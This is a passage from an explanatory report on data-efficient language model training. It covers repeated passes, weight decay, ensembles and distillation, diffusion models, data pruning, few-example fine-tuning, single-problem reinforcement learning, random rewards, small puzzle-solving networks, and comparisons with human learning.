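where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant fitted to the experiments. Doubling the size of the model doubles the penalty, and so does halving the amount of different text.

The researchers used a more detailed version of their law to choose the model size and number of passes for a corpus of 500 million tokens. They did the same with two older laws, then trained all three models with the same amount of computation.

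| Law used to plan the training | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The model chosen using the Chinchilla law had reached a perplexity of 19.0 with half as much computation, so doubling the computation made the model worse. This happened because the law treats every repeated token as new.

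The two teams that studied repetition give opposite advice. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend spending most of any extra computation on more passes over the same text, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and, past a certain point, fewer passes. Some of the confusion comes from how researchers set up their comparisons. Chai and Xiong found that with a fixed corpus, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with two billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number of passes hardly changed.

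### Stronger weight decay

All of these results depend on the rest of the training recipe. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go on a fixed corpus with unlimited computation. Their main corpus was 200 million tokens of web text, about the length of 1,600 novels.

They first tried the obvious approach of increasing the number of passes over the data and the size of the model. Both eventually led to overfitting. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the lowest loss they could reach was 3.75.

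The first improvement was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it away from zero. A pattern that appears in thousands of documents provides that push constantly, but the plumber's telephone number provides it only once per pass through the data. Weight decay therefore tends to erase memorized details before general patterns. Techniques that discourage overfitting like this are called regularization.

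Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that their larger models needed 3.2, over 30 times as much. With the right setting for each size, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. A model ten times as large removes about 90% of the loss above 3.43, so a developer soon gets close to that limit, but on this corpus no single model trained in this way should get below it.

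Lovelace and colleagues found the same effect in their own experiments. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

### Why several models beat one large model

Kim and colleagues' next improvement was an ensemble of models trained on the same 200 million tokens, differing only in their random starting values and the order of the text. Together, three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

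Ensembles help because the members make different mistakes. Suppose that at one point in a text, model A gives the correct next token a probability of 40% and model B gives it 10%, and that at another point these numbers are reversed. Each model's average loss is

−(ln 0.4 + ln 0.1)/2 = 1.61

If the ensemble averages the models' probabilities, it gives the correct token a probability of 25% both times, for a loss of −ln 0.25 = 1.39, which is better than either model alone. The loss rises steeply as the probability of the correct token nears zero, so avoiding very bad predictions lowers the average loss more than making an occasional excellent one. Kim and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which has a similar effect. Averaging two identical models would not lower the loss.

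To explain why several small models can beat one large model with the same total number of parameters, Kim and colleagues point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. A model might recognize a recipe from its list of quantities, its verbs or its layout. According to the theory, once a model has learned one clue that works on nearly all of the training text, it gains little from learning the others. Another model with different starting values may learn a different clue. An ensemble of the two can use both clues, so it can still recognize a recipe that lacks one of them.

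The theory also fits the surprising finding that a large ensemble did best when its members were trained with more passes and less weight decay than was best for a single model. Each member overfits more, but the members probably overfit in different ways, and averaging removes much of the resulting error.

| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, best result | 3.75 | 43 |
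| Strong weight decay, model of unlimited size | 3.43 | 31 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | 26 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 24 |

To measure these gains in terms of data, the researchers also trained standard models on up to 1.6 billion tokens. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss of 3.17.

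The researchers estimated this figure by extending one fitted curve and then fitting another to the results, because nobody can train an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The best ensemble they actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and using it was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much data.

These multiples make the improvement look larger than the differences in loss do. Judging by the researchers' curves, every recipe would end up at a loss of about 1.9 with unlimited text. The standard recipe is 1.85 above that level and the best one is 1.27 above it, so the new methods remove slightly less than a third of the loss that more text could remove. Loss falls so slowly as a corpus grows that the standard recipe needs five times as much text to achieve the same reduction, and a small error in measuring the loss becomes a large error in the multiple.

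The lower loss also led to better answers. On three benchmarks of basic science and common sense, the best ensemble scored about 9% higher than the best model trained without the stronger weight decay. The researchers chose their methods before looking at any benchmark results, which makes the improvement more convincing.

### Putting the ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Distillation removes most of this compute. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate new text, then trained one model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, the new model's was 3.36, and the best ordinary model of that size had reached 3.57. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the ordinary model.

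A single 300-million-parameter model could even teach another of the same size. The student reached a loss of about 3.43, far lower than its teacher's. Both had learned only from the 200 million tokens, without any outside model.

This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because one round of training may not extract all the information in a corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the student combines the clues its teacher learned with those it learns itself, like an ensemble of two models. Mixing in the original text protects against model collapse.

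The researchers tried the same approach on a more practical problem, improving a model's mathematical ability. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, which has three billion parameters, further on mathematical web text, limiting themselves to four billion of the 73 billion tokens in the full collection. The table shows average scores on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
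| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, usual settings | 30.6 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repetition | 35.8 |
| The same, with an ensemble of eight | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, usual settings | 39.2 |

The ensemble beat a model trained on what the researchers count as about 17.5 times as much mathematical text. But the comparison favors the ensemble, because the other model, trained on 73 billion tokens, kept the usual settings. Adjusting the parameters after fewer examples (using smaller batches) raised the score by four points with four billion tokens and might also have helped with 73 billion. Llama had also already learned from a huge amount of other text, so the result shows how little new text a trained model may need for one subject. It is much weaker evidence about training from scratch.

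### The Slowrun

Programmers have long competed to train small language models as quickly as possible. The research group Q Labs runs a contest called the NanoGPT Slowrun that limits data instead of time. Everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text, with no limit on time or computation, and the lowest loss on new text wins.

In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency. An ensemble of ten models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens while using a tenth of the data. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) later raised the gain to 12.9-fold.

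Their method gets many models out of each training run. The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training, starts high, falls over two passes through the data, and then jumps back up. The researchers save a copy of the model just before each jump, when it has settled on a solution. The jump pushes the model towards a different solution, so the next copy makes somewhat different mistakes.

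Each copy is trained to predict the actual next token and also to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible token. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone. If the text has "sofa", for example, the previous copy may also have given "couch" a high probability and "Tuesday" almost none, so the new copy can learn something about what the words mean. Without matching the previous copy's probabilities, the loss rose from 3.003 to 3.028.

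Finally, the researchers used a small amount of separate text to decide how much weight to give each copy in the ensemble. When they restricted the ensemble to eight members, only two of those chosen were among the eight best copies. The other six were individually worse but made up for mistakes the rest had in common.

The multiple of 12.9 cannot be compared with Kim and colleagues' 5.17 because the baselines differ. Kim and colleagues compared their methods with a standard recipe that already used repetition and carefully chosen settings. The Slowrun's baseline is a set of ordinary reference models, and the one trained on 100 million tokens has a loss of 4.73. Mandal and colleagues' own model, trained normally, reached a loss of 3.80 after one pass and 3.37 after four. By the Slowrun's method, these losses already count as 2.3 and 4.0 times as much data. The remaining factor of about three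 comes from hundreds of further passes, the ensemble and the copying of probabilities.

Gaining that remaining factor takes a lot of computation. The best result took 960 passes, or 96 billion tokens of training, to match a reference model that would have needed about 1.3 billion tokens of fresh text. The model also runs ten of its 30 layers five times for every token, which adds to the computation. Going from 256 passes to 960 lowered the loss by only 0.016.

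### Do diffusion models learn more from repeated text?

A diffusion language model learns by filling in blanks instead of predicting the next token. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the rest, including tokens that come after them. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model gets a new prediction task when it sees the same passage again.

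In 2025, separate groups led by Ni and Prabhudesai reported that diffusion language models do better than ordinary ones when both train repeatedly on the same small corpus. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes Ni and colleagues as finding that diffusion models get substantially more value from each unique token. If this advantage were general, a shortage of text would be a good reason to switch to diffusion models.

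In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) noticed that both groups had used the usual weight decay of 0.1, and repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens and models of 257 million parameters.

| Weight decay | Loss of the ordinary model | Loss of the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay eliminated the diffusion model's lead, and results were similar for a smaller and a larger pair of models. The ordinary models had apparently done worse because they lacked the protection against overfitting that diffusion models get automatically from random blanks.

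The ordinary model's small lead in the second row is weak evidence that it learns better. Researchers can calculate only an upper limit on a diffusion model's loss, so its true loss may be lower. Xu and colleagues also chose the strong weight decay to suit ordinary models and applied the same value to the diffusion models. The two kinds of model seem to learn about equally well from a small corpus when both have enough regularization.

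Random blanks can still help an ordinary model a little. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token both from the original text and from a copy with random tokens hidden. A model can't rely on a memorized phrase if part of it is missing, so it has to use more general clues. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317, and it helped with every set of random starting values they tried. They estimate that adding the technique to strong weight decay helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text.

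Its effect on benchmarks is less clear. The largest gain was ten percentage points on a test of yes-or-no questions, but the comparison model scored 45% on that test, which is worse than guessing. Most of the other differences were small.

Xu and colleagues also found a problem with the Chinchilla law. Because the law adds separate terms for model size and data, it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. In their experiments, larger models gained more, since a small model can't use everything in even a small corpus. They propose a law that combines the two:

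L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how sharply the limit shifts from the size of the model to the amount of text. Fitted to models trained on up to 300 million tokens, this law predicted the loss at 400 million to within about 0.006. The Chinchilla law was off by about 0.031.

The new law fits well within the range the researchers tested, but it isn't reliable far outside it. In their fit, the loss falls to 0.306 with unlimited text and model size, while other estimates of this minimum are between about 1.7 and 2.0.

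### Rewriting the corpus

A language model can also enlarge a corpus by rewriting it. If one page says that a bridge opened in 1893, a model trained on that page ten times is trained to retrieve the fact in only one way. A rewritten corpus might include the question "Which bridge opened in 1893?" and a short history of the town that mentions the bridge. Abreu and colleagues found that rephrasing single facts from their invented world helped a model combine them, though the benefit was small.

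Rewriting a page has an advantage over generating data procedurally because it keeps the page's facts, which the output of a cellular automaton, for example, doesn't contain. When Stern and colleagues tested procedurally generated data, it never beat repeating real text at equal total computation.

BeyondWeb, a method from 2025, uses existing language models to rephrase web pages. Those models have already learned from far more text than the pages they rewrite, so they may correct an error, explain a term or add a fact that the page left out. A new model trained on the rewritten pages therefore learns partly from the rewriting models' own training data, which makes this a form of distillation. It can be very useful to a developer, but a good result doesn't show how much information the original pages contained.

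*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025) avoids this problem. It finds pairs of related documents in the corpus, such as two articles about the same event, and trains a model to write the second from the first. The model, trained only on this corpus, then writes many new documents, which the researchers add to the originals. The method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have brought.

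If the improvement follows the data term of the corrected Chinchilla law, 60% of the gain from a twentyfold increase in text equals the gain from about four times as much text, not 12 times, because most of the benefit of extra text comes early. Kim and colleagues measured a similar figure with their ensemble.

The equal-sized teacher and student in Kim and colleagues' experiment also pass this test, as do the ensembles in the Slowrun. None of these methods can add a fact that the corpus lacks.

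### What the savings are worth

Kim and colleagues' methods give a 5.17-fold data saving, equal to about 56 years of growth in the supply of web text at its current rate of about 3% a year. Developers' demand for data is growing much faster, and at the rate their datasets have been growing, the same saving would last less than two years.

The saving also seems to happen only once. Kim and colleagues found that loss fell at nearly the same rate as they added text, whichever recipe they used, so the new methods should save about the same proportion of text at any scale. A developer who has already adopted them needs further improvements or more text to lower the loss again.

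Learning more from a fixed corpus takes much more computation. By the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 200 million tokens should have ten million parameters. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble had seven billion in total, or 700 times as many. If each member made 16 passes over the data, as the researchers' rule for ensembles suggests, the training took about 11,000 times as much computation as one pass with the small model. For a single model, Muennighoff and colleagues needed about 7,000 times as much computation as the usual approach to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens.

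If computation continues to grow five-fold a year, it will take almost six years to grow 11,000-fold, so the largest developers can't soon apply the whole recipe to their whole corpus. They can use the parts that need less computation, such as a few repeated passes and stronger weight decay, and they could apply the parts that need more to small collections of especially valuable text.

The savings may not be as large at that scale. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, while Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion, more than 9,000 times as many. Xu and colleagues stopped at 400 million, and the Slowrun uses 100 million. The evidence for making a few passes over the data is stronger, because Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with 178 billion tokens of training.

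These small experiments are already realistic for many languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that after filtering, one large web collection has only around 100 million tokens of text in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. They also found that when computer code made up as much as half of the training data and a small English corpus supplied the rest, the model did about as well on English tasks as if it had been trained on twice as much English.

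## Can a few well-chosen examples do the work of many?

Repetition, ensembles and stronger weight decay get more out of an unchanged corpus. Developers can also choose which examples to train on. If most of a dataset is redundant, training on a small part of it could work nearly as well as training on all of it.

Error, like loss, usually falls as a power law in the number of training examples, P:

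error ∝ P^(−ν)

The exponent ν is often small. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) note that lowering an error rate from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much data, which corresponds to a ν of about 0.18. They take this slow improvement as a sign that many examples are redundant.

### Why most examples teach little

Suppose a program has to learn the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees. Each example records a temperature and whether the material had melted. After 1,000 examples at random temperatures, the hottest solid sample and the coolest melted one are typically about 0.2 degrees apart. The next random example has only a 0.2% chance of falling between them, and if it falls outside, it adds no information. We could delete the other 998 examples without losing any information about the melting point.

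But we needed all 1,000 measurements to find those two. Pruning, which means deleting examples from an existing dataset, therefore reduces the amount of training but not the amount of data we have to collect. If we could choose each temperature, we could test the middle of the remaining range each time and get just as close in nine measurements.

Sorscher and colleagues worked out the theory for a perceptron, another simple classifier with a flat boundary. One perceptron labels random points and another learns from them. Points far from the boundary are easy, while those near it are hard because a slightly misplaced boundary can put them on the wrong side.

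When a learner trains on P random points, its error falls in proportion to 1/P. If it trains only on a fixed share of the original dataset, such as the hardest tenth, the error falls exponentially at first and then returns to the 1/P rate. The error keeps falling exponentially only if the share kept shrinks as the original dataset grows. This exponential rate is relative to the number of points left after pruning, and the original dataset has to grow faster than that number.

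The theory also requires examples to be ranked accurately by difficulty. The ranking used each point's distance from the boundary of a partly trained perceptron. If that boundary was 10 degrees off, pruning a large dataset to less than 24% of its size brought no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit was 46%.

Real rankings are far from perfect. On ImageNet, the best let the researchers discard about 20% of the pictures with almost no loss of accuracy, and most did worse. All the rankings also removed too many pictures from some classes, which the researchers had to correct. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that such methods generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, and so cannot beat the power law.

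Pruning the training data worked much better for a model that had already learned from other pictures. A vision model pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet did as well when trained on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, as when trained on all of it.

### Hard examples or easy ones?

Sorscher and colleagues found that it is better to keep the hard examples when data is plentiful and the easy ones when it is scarce. With little data, a model must first learn roughly where the boundary between classes lies, and a few unusual examples can distort that estimate.

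The accuracy of the labels matters too. Imagine points spread evenly around a circle, with a straight line through the centre separating two classes. If someone labels the points using a line that is 20 degrees off, 11% of the labels are wrong. All the errors fall within 20 degrees of the true line, where half the labels are wrong. Keeping only these points, which are the hardest to classify, would therefore keep all the errors.

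*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) proves a general version of this for simple classifiers. If an accurate judge selects the examples, it should keep the hard ones when their labels are reliable and the easy ones when their labels are unreliable. In simulations, training on only the hard examples beat training on the full dataset when data was abundant and the labels were accurate. The full dataset was better when data was scarce, the labels were inaccurate, or both.

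They also had an image classifier label pictures from ImageNet and select some of them for training. Keeping the easy pictures worked better when the classifier had learned from 160,000 pictures, but keeping the hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million.

### Filtering and writing pretraining text

Web text is abundant and much of it is poor, so filtering helps more there than on ImageNet, whose creators had already removed many uninformative pictures. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues scored web documents with a small classifier and kept roughly the top-scoring tenth. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the filtered text scored 64% on MMLU, while Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much training computation. Li's *Systematic Explorations for Data-Efficient LLM Training* (2026) also reports significant efficiency gains from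 curating web text and updating models.

The filter's training examples of good text included answers written by GPT-4, so the larger model influenced which documents were chosen.

Microsoft trained its phi models partly on text written by a larger model. The first, phi-1, appeared in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about six billion tokens of filtered code and one billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, more than many much larger models of the time.

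Seven billion tokens is a very small corpus, but phi-1 also depended indirectly on the far larger collection of human text that GPT-3.5 had learned from, which enabled it to write clear textbooks. Training on those textbooks is therefore distillation, as with BeyondWeb's rewritten pages. phi-1 is good evidence that clear explanations and exercises make efficient training material for a small model, but it doesn't show that someone without GPT-3.5 could have reached the same score from seven billion tokens.

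### A thousand examples for a trained model

Fine-tuning, which means training a base model further on a smaller dataset, can work with far fewer examples. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. In 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, people preferred the fine-tuned model's answer or saw no difference.

The base model had already trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly two million times as much text as in the 1,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it what style to answer in.

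Two 2025 projects extended this approach to mathematical reasoning. *LIMO*, by Ye, Huang and colleagues, used 817 worked solutions. *s1*, by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, used 1,000, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality from a pool of 59,000. Both started from a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. Dohmatob and colleagues collected results for this base model from several studies. The two columns come from different studies, so their 1,000-example sets also differ.

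| Training examples | All AIME 2024 problems | Hardest AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 56.7% | 28.4% |
| 10,000 | – | 52.1% |
| 59,000 | 53.3% | – |
| 114,000 | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| 1 million | – | 64.9% |

The first column suggests that 1,000 selected examples did about as well as the 59,000 they came from, which is impressive. The smaller set scored higher by only one problem out of 30, and its 56.7% depends on a technique that makes the model reason for longer during the test. Without that technique, *s1* reports 50%, slightly below the score for the full pool.

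The second column shows the limit of this on the hardest problems, where going from 1,000 examples to a million more than doubled the score. Dohmatob and colleagues explain the contrast by applying their theory to the base model, which is already good at typical problems but poor at the hardest ones. Their theory concerns simple classifiers, so this is more a plausible interpretation than a test of the theory. The scores also depend on more than the number of examples, since 10,000 examples did better than 114,000 from another source.

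Large models wrote the solutions in these sets, so the same accounting problem applies. Each solution contains thousands of tokens of another model's reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the training set to a single mathematics problem. The task is to use the wind pressure on one sail to find the wind speed that would produce a different pressure on a larger sail. The training method, GRPO, does not use worked solutions.

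Training on this problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training instead on 1,209 problems, including this one, raised it to 75.2%.

The model could nearly solve the sail problem before training. It usually completed every step except the last, finding the cube root of 2,048. It gave 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, in 57.8% of attempts, and 12.8, the answer the researchers rewarded, in only 6.3%. So the model did not learn competition mathematics from the information in this problem.

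The training set was also much larger than one example if we count the model's attempts. The model made 1,024 attempts per step, or about 1.9 million by step 1,860. Its success rate on the sail problem approached 100% within the first 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept rising slowly. By the end, it mixed the correct calculation for the sail problem with multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems remained readable.

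Several control experiments suggest where the improvement came from:

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0% |
| Reward for 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Reward for 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| Reward for 929725, an answer it never gives | 64.4% |
| No reward, only encouragement to vary its output | 63.4% |

About 70% of the gain appeared without any reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues find that much of the improvement comes from fixing the form of the answers, whether the model trains on one problem or many. In one example, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave a final answer. They report that training on the sail problem still brought some improvement beyond this. The scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best checkpoint for each test; a run with every part of the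 training loss turned off still scored 39.8%.

The method helped another model family much less. Llama 3.2 3B started at 40.8% on MATH500 and reached 45.8% after training on the one problem and 43.2% after training on all 1,209. The single problem still worked at least as well as the full set, but the model had little latent ability for either to bring out.

### One problem for many subjects

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, looked for a single problem that would improve a model in many subjects. Their best problem was to calculate how many photons of a given wavelength are needed to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA, which involves biology, chemistry and physics. Training Qwen2.5-7B on this problem raised its average score across eight subject areas from 6.4% to 30.8%, compared with 19.5% after training on 8,000 mathematics problems.

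The starting score is suspiciously low. Before this training, the model got 3.3% in computer science on multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, where guessing would give about 10%. It must often have failed to give a usable answer. On the complete MMLU-Pro, the benchmark those questions come from, the same model scored 30.3% before training, 31.7% after training on the 8,000 problems and 37.6% after training on the single DNA problem. The DNA problem still has a real advantage, but the gain is much smaller than the average suggests.

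The result again depended on the base model. With a model derived from Llama, the DNA problem raised the MATH500 score from 8.6% to 14.0%, while the 8,000 problems raised it to 73.0%.

This one example also took a lot of data to make. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 500 candidate problems and agreed on the answers, and another large model helped select the best one. Qwen2.5-7B then made about 290,000 attempts at the chosen problem. In an earlier abstract, *One Sample to Rule Them All* recommended designing better examples "rather than simply increasing data volume", but the 2026 version presents designing better examples as a complement to larger datasets.

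### Improvement from random rewards

If training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, even a meaningless reward might help. In 2025, Shao and colleagues tested this by rewarding answers at random. Right and wrong answers received the same reward on average, so the rewards contained no information about mathematics.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

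One explanation is clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, an update can raise a probability of 10% only to 12%. For a token at 90%, the limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops it from rising. Random updates could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which may lead to more right answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that such updates mainly change how varied the model's output is, and disputes that they exploit informative rewards.

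Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results to this contamination. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards make Qwen more likely to recall memorized answers instead of reasoning.

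Memorization may not explain everything, since other studies report gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests more cleanly what the model itself contributes. It compares two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, and one from five billion tokens later, in the next stage of training. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, but the results still differed, so the cause must lie in what each version had already learned.

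Researchers haven't settled which mechanism matters most. But the one-problem experiments relied heavily on the Qwen family and on MATH500, the combination for which random rewards work best. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a little training can release ability a model already has, but they only very weakly support the claim that it can learn mathematics from one problem.

### Small networks trained on puzzles

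Some small networks learn from few examples without a base model. Their best-known test is ARC-AGI-1, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red". The solver must then produce the missing grid in a new pair.

The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, or HRM, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), has 27 million parameters, which started at random values, and it trained on about 1,000 puzzles. A fast part and a slow part repeatedly update each other, and the model passes its draft answer through the network several times to improve it. The researchers reported a score of about 40%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, measured 32% on non-public puzzles.

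ARC Prize then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five percentage points of the full system, so the two-part design contributed little. Repeatedly refining the answer helped much more.

HRM trains on the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not on the puzzles' answers. When ARC Prize trained it only on those pairs, it still scored 31% on the public test, compared with 41% with the full training set. HRM had apparently learned mostly how to solve these particular puzzles, with limited help from other puzzles.

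The programmers also turned each puzzle into up to 1,000 variants by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. With about three pairs per puzzle, 1,000 puzzles yield up to three million training pairs. As with AlphaGo Zero's rotated positions, the variants add human knowledge but no new rules. ARC Prize found that 300 variants worked nearly as well as 1,000.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified HRM's design. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses a single two-layer network with seven million parameters to revise its answer repeatedly. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. After training on 1,000 difficult sudokus and their variants, it solved 87% of new ones, compared with 55% for HRM.

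When it appeared, the Tiny Recursive Model beat several large language models on ARC-AGI-1, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has since overtaken it, with a score of 97.5% that ARC Prize verified in July 2026. The small networks are still remarkable for their size, and they don't rely on a pretrained model. But each one solves only the kind of puzzle it trained on, while Opus 5 can also write programs and answer questions about history.

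### Counting all the data

Judging a claim about learning from very little data requires counting the data used to train the base model, the data used to train any model that wrote or selected the examples, and every variant or attempt used in training.

| Result | Advertised training set | Data behind the base model | Help from other models | Variants or attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 7 billion tokens | no base model | GPT-3.5 wrote a billion tokens | – |
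| LIMA | 1,000 answers | 1.4 trillion tokens | little | – |
| s1 | 1,000 solutions | up to 18 trillion tokens | a Gemini model wrote the solutions | – |
| Sail problem | 1 problem | trillions of tokens | none for the problem itself | 1.9 million attempts |
| DNA problem | 1 problem | up to 18 trillion tokens | three models wrote 500 candidates | 290,000 attempts |
| HRM | about 1,000 puzzles | no base model | none | up to 1,000 variants per puzzle |

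A company that already has a capable base model may need to pay for only 1,000 more examples, which is a real saving. But LIMA, s1 and the single-problem experiments offer little help to someone who wants to build the base model from less data, because they all start with a base model that has already been trained.

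## Why do people learn from so much less?

Like a fine-tuned model, a person draws on earlier learning, but that learning involved far fewer words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to some 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.

The size of the gap depends on where in that range the models fall. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million. Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", which would require about 200 trillion tokens.

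The human figure is also rough, since reaching 200 million words at 2,000 an hour requires about 16 hours of language a day. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an assumption that children are exposed to two to seven million words a year, which would give 36 to 126 million by the age of 18. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between children and models at three or four orders of magnitude, based on children needing fewer than 100 million words to acquire language. That implies at most a trillion tokens for the model, but Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion.

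These ratios don't measure sample efficiency exactly, because people and models don't end up with the same abilities. A frontier model learns law, medicine and dozens of languages from some of its tokens, and no single person knows all of these.

### What evolution could have passed on

Evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a base model starts from random parameters. Much of pretraining might therefore go toward acquiring what people are born with.

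Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain a trained model. It has about three billion base pairs, each one of four kinds, so it can hold about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Frontier models take up terabytes. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, or 25,000 for every bit in the genome. Genes can't set the strength of each connection separately, so learning during a person's life must set most of them.

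Patel thinks evolution instead found good training settings and loss functions. In people, the equivalent of a loss function would include inborn drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity.

The genome is probably too small to pass on a large body of facts, but even a short program can make learning much more efficient. For example, a convolutional network scans every part of a picture with the same small filters, so once it has learned to detect an edge in one corner, it can detect it anywhere. This rule takes only a few lines of code, and the genome has room for many like it.

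Curiosity may be another compact rule. The LessWrong essay that Byrnes commented on cites Agent57, a program that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in its test. The essay adds that evolution tuned other human drives over a vast number of lifetimes, and that developers would have to repeat some of that tuning to reproduce them.

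### Hiding familiar cues in a video game

People also know a lot before they start a new task. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but has already spent 16 years learning how objects move.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and takes a key to a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same structure. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

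| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Objects are hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| All of these cues hidden | about 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the objects became plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the cues hidden, players died 40 times on average instead of 3.3, and moved almost at random. Many gave up before finishing, so the average may understate how hard this version was.

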